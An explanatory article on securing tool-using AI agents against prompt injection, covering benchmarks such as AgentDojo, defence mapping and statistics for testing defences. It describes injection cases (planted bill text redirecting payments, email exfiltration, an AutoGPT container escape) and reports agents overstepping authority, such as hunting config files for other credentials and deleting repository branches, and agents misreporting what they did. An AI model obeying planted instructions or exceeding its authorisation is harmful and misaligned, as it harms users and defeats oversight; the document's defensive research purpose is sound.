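# Matching defences to the vulnerabilities of tool-using AI agents, and testing whether they work

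## How tool-using agents work and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents write and run code, browse the web, handle email and move money. Their mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's bad text because an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone reviews what it did. Research on preventing such mistakes is young and has grown quickly. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, searched the literature from 2023 to October 2025 and found 128 papers, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defences.

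### Paying a bill, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a collection of test tasks that software scores automatically. Its tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service. In one bank task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file.

To do this the agent needs tools. A tool is a function that the developer describes to the model by its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run one of those functions with particular arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps, and the bill goes through them roughly like this:

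1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call: `read_file`, with the name of the bill's file as the argument.
3. The application runs the function and gets the text of the bill.
4. The application sends everything back to the model: the tool descriptions, the original request, the tool call and the text of the bill.
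5. The model responds to this longer input with another tool call, `send_money`, and fills in the payee and the amount from the bill.

The application then makes the transfer and returns a confirmation. The model needs no more tool calls, so it tells the user that the bill is paid.

The model in this loop only requests tool calls and never runs them itself. The developer's code can therefore always inspect, change or refuse a call before anything happens, which matters for nearly every defence.

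When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent can predict the sequence `read_file`, `send_money` from the request alone, before it opens any file, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn*. But it can't predict the arguments, because the account number and the amount are in the bill, which somebody else wrote. The agent can't pay the bill unless text from an outsider influences the payment.

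### Why a tool's output can pass for the user's request

By the fourth step the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier call and the contents of the file. This input is a single sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI (2025) published the layout for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Special markers open and close each message and name its role, and the roles are ranked from highest to lowest in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If a tool's output conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user's request. The model learned to follow this ranking in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

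In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Developers fixed this with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database engine can never treat a form entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the weakness and should design systems on the assumption that some of it remains.

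Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the user input to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants instructions in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked against Bing's chat assistant. Which kind applies depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and which parts of the system are trusted. For the bill, the obvious attacker is whoever can write to the file. One of the attacker goals in AgentDojo's bank is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

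Role markers seem to fail to protect models because a model represents text that sounds like the user in nearly the same way as text marked as the user, and an outsider can control how text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied this in several models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each role's markers in turn and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Since the words never changed, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. When they ran it on text whose style and markers disagreed, it mostly assigned the role that the text sounded like. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

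Models don't obey every planted command. In a test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. They attribute this to models memorising attack patterns rather than actually tracking where text came from, and they note that human testers still break models that score almost perfectly on benchmarks. If they are right, a model's resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will resist unfamiliar ones.

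Removing the tools an agent doesn't need offers limited protection when the agent has to pay a bill. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the agents ran on an operating-system kernel that refused every function outside the user's task. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. An attacker may not even need to give the agent an instruction. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate route of attack. For example, if a forged invoice contains a fraudster's account number, an agent can pay the fraudster while doing exactly what its user asked.

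### Four causes of a dangerous action

An agent can take a dangerous action even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic permission checker for the company's coding agent, gives four possible reasons for such actions, and only one of them, planted instructions, requires an attacker.

Agents also go wrong through honest mistakes, with no attacker involved. An agent may misjudge what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler mistake, in which the user names the right recipient but the model produces the wrong file name, and the agent sends the recipient a confidential document they have no clearance to see.

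An agent can also understand the goal and still take actions the user didn't authorise. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one example from its incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. A banking agent would do something similar if it found too little money in the current account and drew on the user's savings to cover the bill. This sort of action is hard to spot because the user did want the bill paid, so it looks like competent problem-solving.

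Finally, a model might pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it checks for misalignment in every model it releases. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and it is weak evidence about other models or later ones.

These causes are not always easy to tell apart. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Anthropic counts this as overeager behaviour, but "honest mistake" would fit about as well. Sorting incidents by cause is still useful because defences differ in which causes they address. A filter that searches tool outputs for planted commands doesn't help when nobody planted one. A check on the action just before the software executes it can in principle stop a bad transfer whatever led to it,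 which is why Anthropic put its checker there.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has three standard properties for describing the harm an action does, as distinct from how the action came about. He and colleagues apply these properties to agents before listing specific vulnerabilities.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a case in which a malicious document in a company email led an agent to send sensitive data to a server the attacker controlled, without the user doing anything.

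Integrity means that nobody changes data or actions without authority. The transfer to the attacker's account violates integrity. A subtler violation, described by He and colleagues, occurs when a flight-booking application gives the agent false information about layovers and so steers it to a worse flight.

Availability means that systems work when people need them. An agent can start a program that uses all of a computer's processing time and locks other users out. A person would normally notice and stop the program, but He and colleagues observed in 2024 that agents could not. Kim and colleagues also describe endless loops and costly requests to paid services, which can make an agent too expensive to run.

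### Five measures

Researchers mostly judge defences by five fractions. The denominators for three of them come from AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs each of its 16 user tasks with each of its 9 attacker goals to make 144 attack cases. The other two fractions apply to a checker that approves or blocks individual actions. The hypothetical checker used here reviews 1,050 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. The results in the table are invented.

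| Measure | Fraction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility | user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all user tasks | 12/16 = 75% |
| Utility under attack | attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all attack cases | 90/144 = 62.5% |
| Attack success rate | attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all attack cases | 18/144 = 12.5% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | dangerous actions the checker lets through ÷ all dangerous actions | 5/50 = 10% |
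| False-block rate (false-positive rate) | harmless actions the checker stops ÷ all harmless actions | 20/1,000 = 2% |

Utility under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. An agent can ignore the planted command and still fail to pay the bill, perhaps because the attack text confused it. It can also pay both the bill and the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues would not count that case towards utility under attack, because they require the agent to complete the task without adversarial side effects. Li and colleagues define the measure by completion of the user's task and state no such condition. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking which rule each one used.

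A checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it approves, and its false-block rate is the share of safe actions it blocks. The two are measured separately because overall accuracy can hide misses. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a checker that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. A rate is also less certain when it is based on few actions. Anthropic reports that its checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. That 17% is nine actions, and a standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 9% to 30%.

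### Why one number misleads

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of 0/144. It also has a clean utility of 0/16.

Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start, on 60 tasks that all require the agent to revise its plan along the way. With each of the four models in their main comparison, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero but completed no tasks. On AgentDojo, where an agent can plan most tasks in advance, CaMeL keeps attack success near zero and still completes many tasks. So the zero attack success rate on Li and colleagues' tasks reflects a poor fit between the defence and the tasks, which can be seen only in the task completion rates.

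In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two pairs of defences. The first pair required a recorded confirmation for risky tools and checked the arguments of each call. The second put a warning in the model's instructions and filtered for suspicious keywords. In 360 attack cases with fixed attack texts, no attack succeeded against either pair, while 33% succeeded against the undefended agent. On 20 harmless tasks, the agent completed all 20 with the first pair and none with the second. The test was small and used the author's own testbed, but that difference is too large to be noise.

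Defending an agent does not have to make it much less useful. *CT0* (2026) tested cybersecurity models as guards for agents on AgentDojo tasks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4 in 64, but harmless tasks completed also fell, from 23 in 32 to 13 in 32. With another guard, only 2 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 of 32 harmless tasks. A simple pattern-matching guard was the best by attack success rate alone, since it stopped every attack, but under attack the agent then completed only 18 of 64 user tasks, compared with 42 with no guard.

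A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that is too weak to finish the attacker's task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how often web agents began to follow planted instructions and how often they achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, agents began to comply in 16% to 86% of cases but reached the goal in only 0% to 17%. The conference version calls this "security by incompetence". The tests used early-2025 models, and this protection weakens as models improve. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

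## Listing the vulnerabilities and assigning a defence to each

A natural way to secure an agent is to list what can go wrong and choose a defence for each item. He et al., at the University of California, Davis, tried this in 2024, when most research on agents aimed to make them more capable. They borrowed heavily from ordinary computer security, which already has standard solutions to many of the problems.

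### The UC Davis list

Their threat model assumes that the agent reads and writes only text, has at least one tool, and runs every tool call the model generates. It also assumes that the server the agent runs on is secure, that users can reach that server only through the agent's interface, and that the programs the agent runs have no memory errors that would let an attacker execute code remotely.

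These assumptions cover which parts of the system to trust, but not who the attacker is. Attackers are introduced later, with the individual vulnerabilities: a user who makes malicious requests, or an application whose documentation contains instructions aimed at the agent. The assumptions also limit what can be claimed for the defences, because they exclude instructions hidden in images and break-ins to the server.

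Several of the vulnerabilities arise because many people share one agent. A web server keeps its users apart with sessions, giving each visitor an identifier and filing their requests under it. An agent service that sends everyone's requests to the model through one account can mix up requests from different users, and then reveal one user's data to another or act for the wrong person. Other problems arise if the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on users' conversations. A user could pollute the model with messages that look harmless individually but do damage when combined as training data. The model might also memorise private details, such as the account number a banking agent needed, and reveal them to someone else.

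The remaining vulnerabilities depend on what the agent can reach. On its own computer, an agent with a command line can read confidential files, alter important ones or use up processing time. Over the internet, it can scrape a service's data, scan the service for weaknesses or overload it with requests. An agent can overload a service without malice, because some agents plan by trying an action, looking at the response and trying again.

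| Vulnerability | Cause | Property harmed | Proposed defence | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up user sessions | The service loses track of which requests belong to which user | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | A session identifier, with each session's history stored under it | Argument |
| Model pollution | Fine-tuning on malicious or skewed conversations | Integrity | Filtering out malicious data; a small set of trainable parameters for each user (prompt tuning) | Argument |
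| Privacy leaks | Fine-tuning on private conversations | Confidentiality | Encrypting data before the model sees it; prompt tuning for each user | Experiment for encryption, argument for prompt tuning |
| Local harm by the agent program | Model errors, malicious requests or planted instructions, combined with unrestricted access | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | A sandbox that limits files, processor, memory and storage | Experiment |
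| Harm to remote services | Unrestricted requests to outside services | Confidentiality and availability of the remote service | Lists of allowed and forbidden services; limits on the rate of requests | Argument |

He and colleagues tested only two of these defences. In one experiment, a container, a common form of sandbox, stopped every harmful command the model generated. In the other, they checked whether a model was still useful for editing text and doing arithmetic when the data was encrypted. They did not try to extract the data, so the claim that encryption prevents leaks depends on the properties of the encryption itself.

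Session identifiers and rate limits are standard in web applications, so there is decent reason to expect them to help agents too. But the paper leaves some practical questions open, including how to tell which requests belong to the same session, when to close a session, and how to pass the identifier to the company that hosts the model. There is less evidence for prompt tuning. It freezes the main model and trains a few extra parameters on one user's history, so in principle no information passes between users, but the paper reports no trial of it on an agent.

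### What later lists add

The UC Davis list by He and colleagues has no separate entry for indirect prompt injection. They treat planted instructions as one cause of local harm and rely on the sandbox to contain the result. The 2026 lists all give prompt injection its own entry, and Kim and colleagues also separate the attacker's way in from the resulting harm. They list six ways in, grouped by how much access the attacker has, and seven risks, some of which lead to others. The UC Davis list mixes the two, since model pollution is a way in and a privacy leak is an outcome.

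Tool supply chains are one of the main additions. A developer may install tools, plugins or packaged skills that strangers wrote, and any of them may be malicious or become so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also deliver a prompt injection, because its output goes straight into the model's input.

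Memory is another vulnerability. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and false or malicious notes can influence the agent long after the original source is gone. The 2024 UC Davis paper raised the concern that users could contaminate a model through retraining. Contaminating memory requires no retraining, and an outsider may be able to do it through a document the agent reads during an ordinary task. For this vulnerability, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, recommend checking what the agent writes to memory, recording where each entry came from, and gradually expiring old entries. They note that expiry can also delete the context that made memory useful.

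Agents also increasingly delegate work to other agents. An agent with few permissions may get a more privileged one to act for it, so Kim and colleagues discuss access controls between agents. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing each agent alone isn't enough. However, their paper deliberately looks ahead to threats that few people have yet observed in practice.

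The Frontier Model Forum also divides responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool makers, third-party services and users. This division affects the choice of defence, because a company that rents access to a model usually can't retrain it to resist injections but can restrict which files and network connections the agent can use.

Longer lists can omit vulnerabilities that shorter ones include. Mixed-up user sessions have no entry of their own in any of these three later lists, even though Kim and colleagues cite incidents in which agent vulnerabilities exposed users' chat histories. There is also less research on the new entries. Of the 19 representative studies that Xu and Chen compare, 13 concern the model's input or its tools, two concern stored state, and two concern plugins and communication between agents.

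*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found a similar gap by sorting 116 papers into a grid of seven agent-system layers and four timescales on which an attack can unfold. Seven of the 28 cells contained no defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks, all slow-acting or dormant. Chu sorted the papers alone and doesn't claim the counts are exact, but the shortage of work on slow attacks fits Xu and Chen's figures.

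### Where one-to-one matching breaks down

The UC Davis list's "local harm" category combines several vulnerabilities that occur on the same computer but need different defences. He and colleagues include both the misleading flight-booking application and the agent that sends the wrong confidential file. A sandbox stops neither if the user's task requires the agent to consult the application, read the file and send messages. The agent would need some check on the application's claims in the first case and on the outgoing file in the second.

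Even a narrow vulnerability can need more than one defence. Kim and colleagues examined five published vulnerabilities in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. In one, planted instructions could lead the agent to overwrite a configuration file and so escape its container. The developers made the file read-only, which prevents the overwrite, but planted instructions can still lead the agent to do something else. Kim and colleagues judged that the patches for all five vulnerabilities likewise addressed the consequences and not the causes.

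Conversely, one defence can cover several causes. AutoGPT checked shell commands against a list of allowed ones, but it looked only at the first word, so a dangerous command later in the same line could pass. An attacker could exploit this, or the model could produce such a line by itself while attempting a complicated task. Checking the whole line would catch both. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has a table that gives each paper one threat and one type of defence. Even so, isolation or sandboxing appears against five different threats.

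A more serious problem is that a list of individual faults can miss harms that arise only from combinations. For example, an email agent might read a stranger's message containing planted instructions, then collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user has permitted the agent to read and send mail, so a check that considers each call separately may approve them all. The leak happens only because the contents of one call end up in another. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) also studies a leak through two ordinary tools, one that looks up stored details about the user and one that makes web requests.

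The Frontier Model Forum recommends a rule for agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The email attack needs all three, so removing any one of them blocks it. For example, the agent might read mail only from trusted senders or send it only to approved recipients, though either restriction makes it less useful.

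Defences can also interfere with one another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a filter that cleans the model's input but also removes safety instructions that a later check relies on. Each defence might pass its own test and still fail when a developer installs both.

### An experiment on matching

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested whether defences and vulnerabilities match one to one. The targets were four small programs that imitate an AI service and mostly echo their input. The first had no defences. The second had only a filter that refused requests containing suspicious phrases, and the third had only usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second from any one address. The fourth had both, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter that removed credentials and personal data. An automated scanner sent 17 attack probes to each target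 and counted the signs of vulnerability in the responses. Ten repetitions gave identical counts.

| Problem | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open without a login | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
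| Unlimited consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As one-to-one matching would predict, the phrase filter removed the two problems it was meant for and no others. With the usage limits on, four problems disappeared from the scanner's results, although Maiorano designed the limits for only one, unlimited consumption. The scanner sent its probes in quick succession from a single address, so the rate limit rejected many of them before they could reveal anything. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 attack texts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the usage limits blocked none of them. A company that later raised the limit for its heaviest users could bring back a disclosure problem it had never known about.

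Only the full set of defences closed the open tools, but it was also the only configuration with a login for them. The login alone may have been enough, and the experiment can't show whether the other defences were needed. Its targets were also too simple to show much about how well the defences would protect a real agent. The experiment does show how easily testers can credit the wrong defence.

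### The case for keeping the mapping

Matching defences to vulnerabilities is still worthwhile because it produces claims that an experiment can refute, such as "a container stops harmful shell commands". A general claim such as "the agent has several layers of protection" is much harder to refute, because people can attribute any failure to a missing layer and any success to the layers as a whole.

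When a system that combines several defences stops an attack, a developer can't tell from the result alone which defence to copy. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 17 studies of defences and found filtering in 60% of them, controls on the running agent in 70% and strategies using several agents in 35%, with many studies using more than one mechanism. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since *k* defences that are each either on or off give 2<sup>*k*</sup> configurations. For the 12 types of defence in Kim and colleagues' survey, that is 4,096. A mapping narrows the choice by predicting which defence should matter for which attack.

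The mapping can be a grid in which one defence appears against several vulnerabilities, with extra rows for dangerous combinations, such as private data together with untrusted content and external communication. Each filled cell still needs evidence that the defence works. Chu warns that the survey's grid records the coverage that papers claim, not how well their defences work. Maiorano's phrase filter, for example, removed every jailbreak finding in the original scan but blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks in the larger set of attack texts.

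## Designing an experiment that can show a defence works

To find out whether a defence works, researchers run the same agent with and without it, both under attack and in ordinary use, and compare the results. A sound experiment has seven steps:

1. State the claim and the threat model.
2. Choose user tasks and attack goals.
3. Run the same attack cases with the defence and without it.
4. Judge each run by what changed in the environment, not by what the model said.
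5. Run the user tasks without any attack, again with and without the defence.
6. Repeat the runs.
7. Report the uncertainty.

### Stating the claim

A claim precise enough to test might be that an outsider who can edit one file can get a particular banking agent to send money to a new account in at most 1% of cases. This claim specifies the attacker, the agent and the harm, and the 1% limit determines how many cases the experiment needs.

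In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared several kinds of defence, including monitors, which are ordinary programs that check each tool call before it runs. They counted a run as a failure if the agent carried out any call with side effects that the user's request did not authorise. They described five attackers, from one who plants a simple instruction to one who controls the model completely, and assumed that none could tamper with the monitor, its policy, the tools or the channel for human approval. They also fixed five hypotheses before running their main experiments. Predictions made in advance are better evidence, because researchers who compare a dozen defences on several measures can usually find some comparison that looks impressive afterwards.

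### Tasks, attacks and checks in AgentDojo

AgentDojo shows how the next steps work in practice. Each of its four environments is a set of simulated accounts, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, which the agent's tools can read and change. Some of the text, such as the body of an email, has a placeholder for the attack where an outsider could realistically write something. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so the software can work out which placeholders the agent will read and put the attack in one of those. If the agent never read the attack, the defence would appear to work even if it did nothing.

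Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attack goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Chat service | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Every user task and attack goal has its own check, a short function that compares the accounts before and after the run. For the bank, one check can look for the correct payment and another for a transfer to the attacker. The agent's own report is poor evidence because it may claim to have ignored an instruction it followed. Using a second language model as the judge is also risky. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection that takes over the agent may take over the judge too.

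The judge must also be independent of the defence. If the program that blocks dangerous calls also decides which calls were dangerous, its measured miss rate will be zero even if it lets dangerous calls through. Aljumaily and colleagues used a judge that doesn't use any of the defences, and they had two people label a set of cases to compare its labels with theirs.

Automatic checks can also have bugs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the user's task requires. In one case the attack text replaces the items and amounts in a bill, so no agent could pay it correctly. The paper also found a check that fails the agent for sending two messages when the task called for one, even if one of them is right. Fixing such problems raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, while the attack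 success rate stayed at 34%. Older AgentDojo papers may therefore overstate how much attacks disrupt the user's work, but the security figures for this agent are still valid.

By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan.

### Single-step tests

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a simpler test, *InjecAgent*. They assume the agent has already made the right first tool call, and they give it a prepared result that contains the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent next calls the harmful tool. Stealing data takes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it, and GPT-4 simulates the result of the first. Pairing 17 user requests with 62 attack goals gives 1,054 cases.

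GPT-4 also drafted the attack goals, and about 30% of its drafts lacked a detail that the harmful tool needed, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for. Zhan and colleagues added these details by hand. Without them, the test would have wrongly scored an agent that stopped to ask about the currency as having resisted the attack.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack, including poisoned memory, in ten settings such as finance and e-commerce. The agent splits each task into two parts, picks tools for each and receives prepared results.

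| | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per user task | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack succeeds when | The accounts show that the attacker's goal was met | The agent calls the harmful tool, and for data theft also sends the data | The agent calls the attacker's tool |
| User's task succeeds when | The accounts or the answer are correct | Not measured | The agent has called the expected tools |

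Scoring by tool calls can give badly misleading results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them. When they let the agent choose freely from the full set, attack success against undefended GPT-4o fell from 74% to 9%. They also found that a Llama model got perfect utility scores by calling every available tool at every step. They recommend that researchers stop using figures from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent in security evaluations.

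Multi-step tests seem better for judging defences, because a single-step test cannot show whether an agent recovers from a blocked call and finishes the user's task. InjecAgent can still serve as a quick screen for models that follow injected instructions immediately. Running all 629 AgentDojo attack cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, so cost is not much of a reason to avoid multi-step tests.

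### Why the undefended run is essential

A defended agent's low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on Command R+ with no defence succeeded in only 0.95% of cases (6 of 629). A filter that did nothing would have appeared to stop more than 99% of attacks on this model. This is probably another case of "security by incompetence", since Command R+ completed only a quarter of the user tasks.

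The same problem can affect individual attack goals. One goal in the travel agency is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded against undefended GPT-4o, which often did one half but not the other. Researchers can detect such goals by giving them to the agent as ordinary user requests. If the agent fails even then, the case can't show whether a defence works. AgentDojo includes this check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). For a similar reason, *MELON* (2025), which presents a defence of the same name, left out a set of image-based attacks that succeeded only 1% of the time against GPT-4o.

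If the defence checks tool calls, researchers can separate its contribution from the model's more directly by recording both the calls the model requests and the calls that run. Aljumaily and colleagues did this to test a monitor in 156 attack episodes with each of two small open models. One model requested the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the other in 84%, so the monitor had many dangerous calls to stop. It let the call through in 1.3% and 7.7% of all episodes, respectively, or about 2% and 9% of the episodes in which the model requested it.

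The runs with and without the defence should otherwise be identical, with the same model version, settings and attack texts. Researchers can then compare them case by case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models. If attacks succeed in 30 of 100 cases without the defence and in 20 with it, the defence might have stopped 10 attacks and let in no new ones. If it had no real effect, and each changed case was equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. But the same totals could arise if the defence stopped 25 attacks while 15 others newly succeeded, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Researchers need the case-by-case results to tell these situations apart.

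### What zero successes can show

Suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding and that the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no successes in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

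| Independent cases, no successes | 95% upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 144 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 629 | 0.5% |

If a sandbox stops 76 harmful commands out of 76, the true failure rate could still be nearly 4%. The two-sided 95% interval that many papers use has an upper limit of 4.7%. To support the claim that attacks on the banking agent succeed in at most 1% of cases, researchers would need about 300 independent cases with no successful attacks.

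Published tables often make a zero look more certain than it is. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), attacks on a small Llama model succeeded 4.24% of the time before extra training, and 0.91% and 0.00% of the time after two versions of that training. Only the zero has no confidence interval. All the percentages fit a total of 330 cases, which would give the zero an upper bound of about 0.9% and mean that the two trained versions differ by three successful attacks.

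Bhagwatkar and colleagues report "0.00 ±0.00" for their own defence on AgentDojo. The second number is the spread between three runs, which is zero because the three results were identical. The usual formula for a confidence interval also understates the uncertainty here, because its width is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the observed rate *p* is zero.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter that stopped every fixed attack text but let 28% through once the attacker could revise the text.

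### Why ten runs are not ten cases

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same test case can end differently each time. An attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing in a single run and about a 35% chance of failing in all of ten runs. It is therefore worth repeating each case, especially if a real attacker could send the same email many times. But repeated runs only show how reliably the agent handles one scenario, and it may behave quite differently in another.

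Imagine an experiment with five scenarios, ten runs of each and no successful attacks. If the 50 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 5.8%. If the scenario completely determined the outcome, there would be only five independent observations and the bound would be 45%. Statisticians describe the range in between with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 runs give about as much information as nine independent runs. Researchers can't estimate the correlation when every run has the same outcome, so after a perfect score the cautious choice is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size.

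Pairing user tasks with attack goals creates the same problem. A perfect score on AgentDojo's 629 cases gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the attack success rate if all the cases are independent. If the outcome depended only on the user task, there would be 97 independent observations and the bound would be about 3%. If it depended only on the attack goal, there would be 27, and the bound would be over 10%.

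The error bars on clean utility can be too narrow for this reason. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's clean utility as 69%, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. That is the margin for 629 independent trials, but there are only 97 user tasks, for which the same formula gives about 9 points. If a defence appears to lower clean utility by 6 points, the drop could look like a clear loss with the narrower margin but like noise with the wider one.

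*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related cases as a group. These can be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating them. Another method is to repeatedly draw whole scenarios at random from the results and measure how much the overall rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that each appear in several paraphrases.

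Even without such methods, a paper can list its results by scenario. The 7.7% in the monitor experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues is 12 successful attacks in 156 episodes across 13 tasks, an average of 12 episodes per task. The monitor could have failed every time on one task, in which case a developer could look for a single gap in the policy. It could also have failed once on each of 12 tasks, which would make it slightly unreliable almost everywhere.

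### Errors that flatter a defence

Most of the mistakes that make a defence look better than it is leave some trace in a paper's tables.

| Design error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| No undefended comparison | No row for "no defence", or a rate in that row that is already near zero |
| Usefulness not measured | Attack success rates with no clean utility beside them |
| Results taken from different experiments | Rows marked as copied from other papers, or a baseline that differs from theirs |
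| Narrow choice of cases | Fewer tasks, goals or environments than the benchmark contains |
| Failed runs left out | Totals that differ between rows, or a rate calculated over "valid" outputs |
| Too few models | One model, or only an average over several |
| Test data too similar to training data | A random split of one dataset |
| Harmless examples too easy | A single false-block rate, measured on ordinary text |
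| Zero treated as certainty | 0% with no interval, or no count of separate scenarios |
| Only fixed attacks | One named attack throughout |

For example, one injection detector would look perfect in a results table that left out clean utility. In a customer-service test by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, it cut attack success from 56% to zero, but clean utility fell from 52% to 7%.

Their main AgentDojo table also shows how copied results can mislead. One simple defence repeats the user's request after each tool call. Its figures in the table, including a clean utility of 85.5%, match those that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 to two decimal places. Undefended GPT-4o scored 69% in the 2024 experiment and 83% in the newer one, so repeating the request appears to add 16 points of utility against the old baseline but only 2 or 3 against the new one.

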